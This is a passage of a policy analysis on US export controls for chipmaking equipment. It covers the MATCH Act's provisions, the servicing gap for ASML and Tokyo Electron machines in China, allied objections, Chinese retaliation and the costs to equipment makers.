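Chipmaking equipment is the largest export to China from the Netherlands, the second-largest from Japan and the third-largest from the United States, according to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. His comments appear in *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026), a press release announcing a bill that would extend US equipment controls to allied suppliers. McGuire also says that China has exploited gaps in the controls to buy "hundreds of billions of dollars' worth" of advanced tools, but he doesn't say over what period.

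China provided 27% of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. ASML expects that share to fall to about 20% in 2026, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). China's share would also fall if ASML's sales elsewhere grew faster, so the decline is not good evidence that the controls are working. CSIS estimates that China's own lithography production meets only about 1% of its needs, which is a better sign of its dependence.

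In the senators' press release, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, calls equipment controls critical to the US lead in AI computing power. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, went further in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), saying that China can't make its own chips without this equipment. His claim may be roughly right about future factories, but China already has many foreign machines, and immersion lithography is good enough for some advanced chips.

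Even if the controls as a whole have been effective, the zero threshold may have contributed little. The FDP rule covers most of the same machines, and § 734.4(a)(8) exempts exporters in the Netherlands and Japan, which supply the lithography machines that China finds hardest to replace.

### Exempting allies, and the servicing gap

The exclusions give other governments a reason to adopt equivalent controls. But a country already on BIS's list keeps its exclusion even if its controls are weaker than the American ones. Its companies can then sell what American companies can't, which US officials call "backfilling". *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, complained about this to Congress in June 2025 and threatened unilateral action.

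The biggest gap is probably servicing. Chipmaking machines need constant calibration, repair and new parts, and manufacturers keep staff at their customers' factories to do this work. According to the ChinaTalk newsletter article *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials can't service machines in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can.

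A zero threshold alone doesn't close this gap, because it doesn't stop a Dutch company's engineer from repairing a machine already in Shanghai.

It's unclear how much damage ending servicing would do. ChinaTalk cites experts who think the machines would stop working within a year, but doubts that the factories would stop running. Most of the engineers who service the machines are Chinese, and Chinese chipmakers could hire them if ASML and Tokyo Electron left.

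Parts would be harder to replace. Immersion machines need new lasers from time to time, usually from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. Lasers that Cymer makes in California are subject to the EAR, but Gigaphoton's aren't automatically. ChinaTalk suggests that a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might eventually supply a substitute. Ending foreign servicing would probably make Chinese factories less productive well before it closed any of them.

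### The MATCH Act as introduced

Members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. It would give allied governments a deadline to match US controls and require the US government to act alone if they didn't. The bill covers sales of certain machines to anywhere in China, as well as sales and servicing of a much wider range of items at particular Chinese factories.

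The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) defines an "applicable item" as anything that is subject to the EAR or that the government could make subject to it. The definition includes direct products of US technology and any foreign-made item "with more than zero percent de minimis controlled United States-origin content".

That wording is clumsy, because "de minimis" refers to the allowance, not the content, but it must mean that any controlled American content is enough to bring foreign-made equipment under US export controls. The bill is broader than BIS's zero-threshold provisions of December 2024, which require an American chip. Under the bill, an American valve could be enough if it needed a license for China.

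The definition also includes items containing chips "presumptively" designed or produced with technology, software or equipment subject to the EAR. This would write something like BIS's Red Flag 26 into statute. It would also make the dispute over license-free American chips less important, since a machine containing one would probably be an applicable item anyway.

The bill would keep some machines out of China altogether, including all immersion lithography machines, however precise, and cryogenic etching tools, which etch at very low temperatures. It also presumes that everything under ECCNs 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993 belongs on that list. It restricts factories that make advanced-node chips in China, plus any facility of Huawei, SMIC, the chipmaker Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or a Chinese toolmaker. Both sets of controls exempt existing factories that foreign companies own,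 which matters to South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix.

The process would work as follows:

1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, BIS and the State Department list the machines and factories. Meanwhile, they ask every allied country that makes such machines to adopt matching controls, including a policy of denying licenses to supply or service the restricted factories.
2. By day 150, they either certify to Congress that all these countries have done so or name the ones that haven't.
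3. For the countries they name, they must extend US jurisdiction to the machines, prohibit exports of applicable items to the restricted factories and refuse licenses for servicing there.

The agencies could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if allied governments were already taking concrete steps. They could lift the controls for a country that later complied, but would have to reimpose them if that country weakened its own controls. The act would expire after five years, so ChinaTalk exaggerates when it describes the controls as "almost immutable" once Congress passes them.

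Suppose the $10 million etching machine with a $40 American chip is going from Japan to a SMIC factory. At present, the chip doesn't bring the machine under the EAR through § 734.4(a)(8), because the seller is in a country on BIS's list. Under the bill, that would no longer be enough. If Japan hadn't matched the US controls by the deadline, Washington would have to prohibit the shipment, even if the chip were replaced with a controlled American valve.

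### What Congress changed

The bill's first version alarmed equipment makers in the United States and abroad, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026). Representative Michael Baumgartner, the bill's sponsor, offered a narrower version, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| | As introduced | Baumgartner's substitute |
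|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licenses to supply restricted factories | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at those factories | License needed, with a policy of denial | License needed, with no policy of denial |
| Countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools | Yes | No |
| "More than zero percent" clause | Yes | Yes |
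| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

The substitute kept the countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion machines. It also spelled out how Washington might act against a country that missed the deadline, including by removing the EAR's existing license exemptions for allied countries.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 36 to 8 on April 22, after adopting another Baumgartner amendment by voice vote (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026). By July, lawmakers were trying to add the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

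On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding a group of chip bills to the defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that only Scott's approval was still needed. Two other bills in the group, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, deal with AI chips themselves.

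As of December 5, 2026, the MATCH Act was not yet law, and Congress still had to hold its final vote on the defense bill. In the version Faisal describes, companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China but would not be banned outright from doing so. Faisal gives the deadline as 150 days, so negotiators seem to have dropped the committee's longer deadline.

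### Objections from allies, and the risk of retaliation

The Dutch government objects to the bill in principle because it thinks each country should set its own export rules. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten criticized the bill again in early December, standing beside French President Emmanuel Macron (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'*, 2026).

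The bill's supporters reply that Washington has already tried persuasion. Since late 2022, American officials have been asking the Dutch and Japanese to align their controls, with some success, but gaps remain. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, endorsed the bill because it puts partnership before extraterritorial controls.

A 1982 precedent supports the critics. The Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told companies to continue, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk, which recounts the episode, argues that the MATCH Act is different because it follows years of negotiation and threatens the profits of a few companies rather than Europe's energy supply. These differences are real but don't answer the Dutch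 objection, which is about who has the authority to decide.

The deadline also poses a practical problem. CSIS argues that new controls would need slow legislative work in the Netherlands and Japan, and that BIS has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements. CSIS overstates its case when it says that neither country can impose controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, since both have put immersion lithography machines on their national lists. But the Dutch control came almost ten months after the American rule took effect, about twice as long as the bill would allow.

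China could retaliate against the allies as well as the United States. CSIS points to Nexperia, a chip company in the Netherlands. The Dutch government took control of it in 2025, partly because of US pressure over the 50% ownership rule, and China's response disrupted supplies so badly that Honda had to shut down facilities in Mexico. In April 2026, China combined its export controls and anti-sanctions powers in a single framework. When lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act to the defense bill, Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

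ChinaTalk suggests that China might react less strongly to an act of Congress than to a decision by President Trump, because Trump could tell Beijing that his administration had no control over what Congress did. That may help the White House, but it would do little for the Netherlands, because China would still have a reason to press the Dutch government not to comply.

### Costs to manufacturers and suppliers

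ASML has the most to lose. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of its sales are at risk. JPMorgan estimates that the controls would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). The effect will depend heavily on how readily Washington grants servicing licenses.

American toolmakers have mixed interests. They complain that foreign competitors can sell and service machines in China when they can't, so they would benefit if allies matched the existing controls, but they would lose sales under any new countrywide ban. One example is the cryogenic etching tools that the House committee removed from the bill, which both Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make.

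American parts suppliers face a different risk, which BIS raised in 2008. Foreign manufacturers may redesign their machines to avoid American parts. The FDP rule makes such a redesign much less useful, since a machine with a Taiwanese chip in place of the American one will usually still be subject to the EAR.

Dutch and Japanese companies currently have even less reason to redesign their machines, because § 734.4(a)(8) leaves their 25% allowance in place. The MATCH Act could take away that advantage. It would also make other American parts relevant to whether a machine is controlled, though removing them wouldn't exempt a machine that still contained ordinary chips. American suppliers face a greater risk in the long run, if foreign companies develop whole supply chains without US technology.

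Another complaint is that tracing a single chip through a supply chain costs too much. A company can avoid most of this cost by accepting BIS's presumption and applying for a license if it needs one. A zero threshold is also simpler than the ordinary calculation in one respect, because the company only has to find one qualifying part and doesn't have to value the rest. If the US government would refuse a license, the lost sale is likely to cost the company far more than the paperwork.

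The controls could also raise the price of memory chips, which AI data centers need in large quantities. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML's machines, and CSIS warns that cutting off their supply would worsen a shortage in which memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. This price increase is hard to avoid because limiting China's production of advanced memory is one of the controls' aims.

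### Whether controls speed up Chinese toolmaking

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster, according to Stanciuc. Dassen has a commercial interest here, but others agree. The Dutch parliament warned Congress that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). CSIS adds that the United States loses leverage over China as China buys less Western equipment.

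China is trying to replace foreign tools regardless of the controls. According to CSIS, it began requiring chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers in December 2025, while ASML could still sell many machines there. Allowing more sales wouldn't end that policy. But a chipmaker that can buy a better foreign machine has less reason to help a Chinese supplier improve its machines, so the controls probably speed up the shift to domestic tools.

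The rule's effect is likely to vary by type of machine. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level that advanced chips require, though they may be slower and hard to produce in sufficient numbers. Controls on these tools could cost foreign companies sales without holding China back for long. But China has no good substitute for ASML's lithography machines. ChinaTalk thinks that if China's existing ASML machines stopped working, its advanced chipmaking might not recover for some years.
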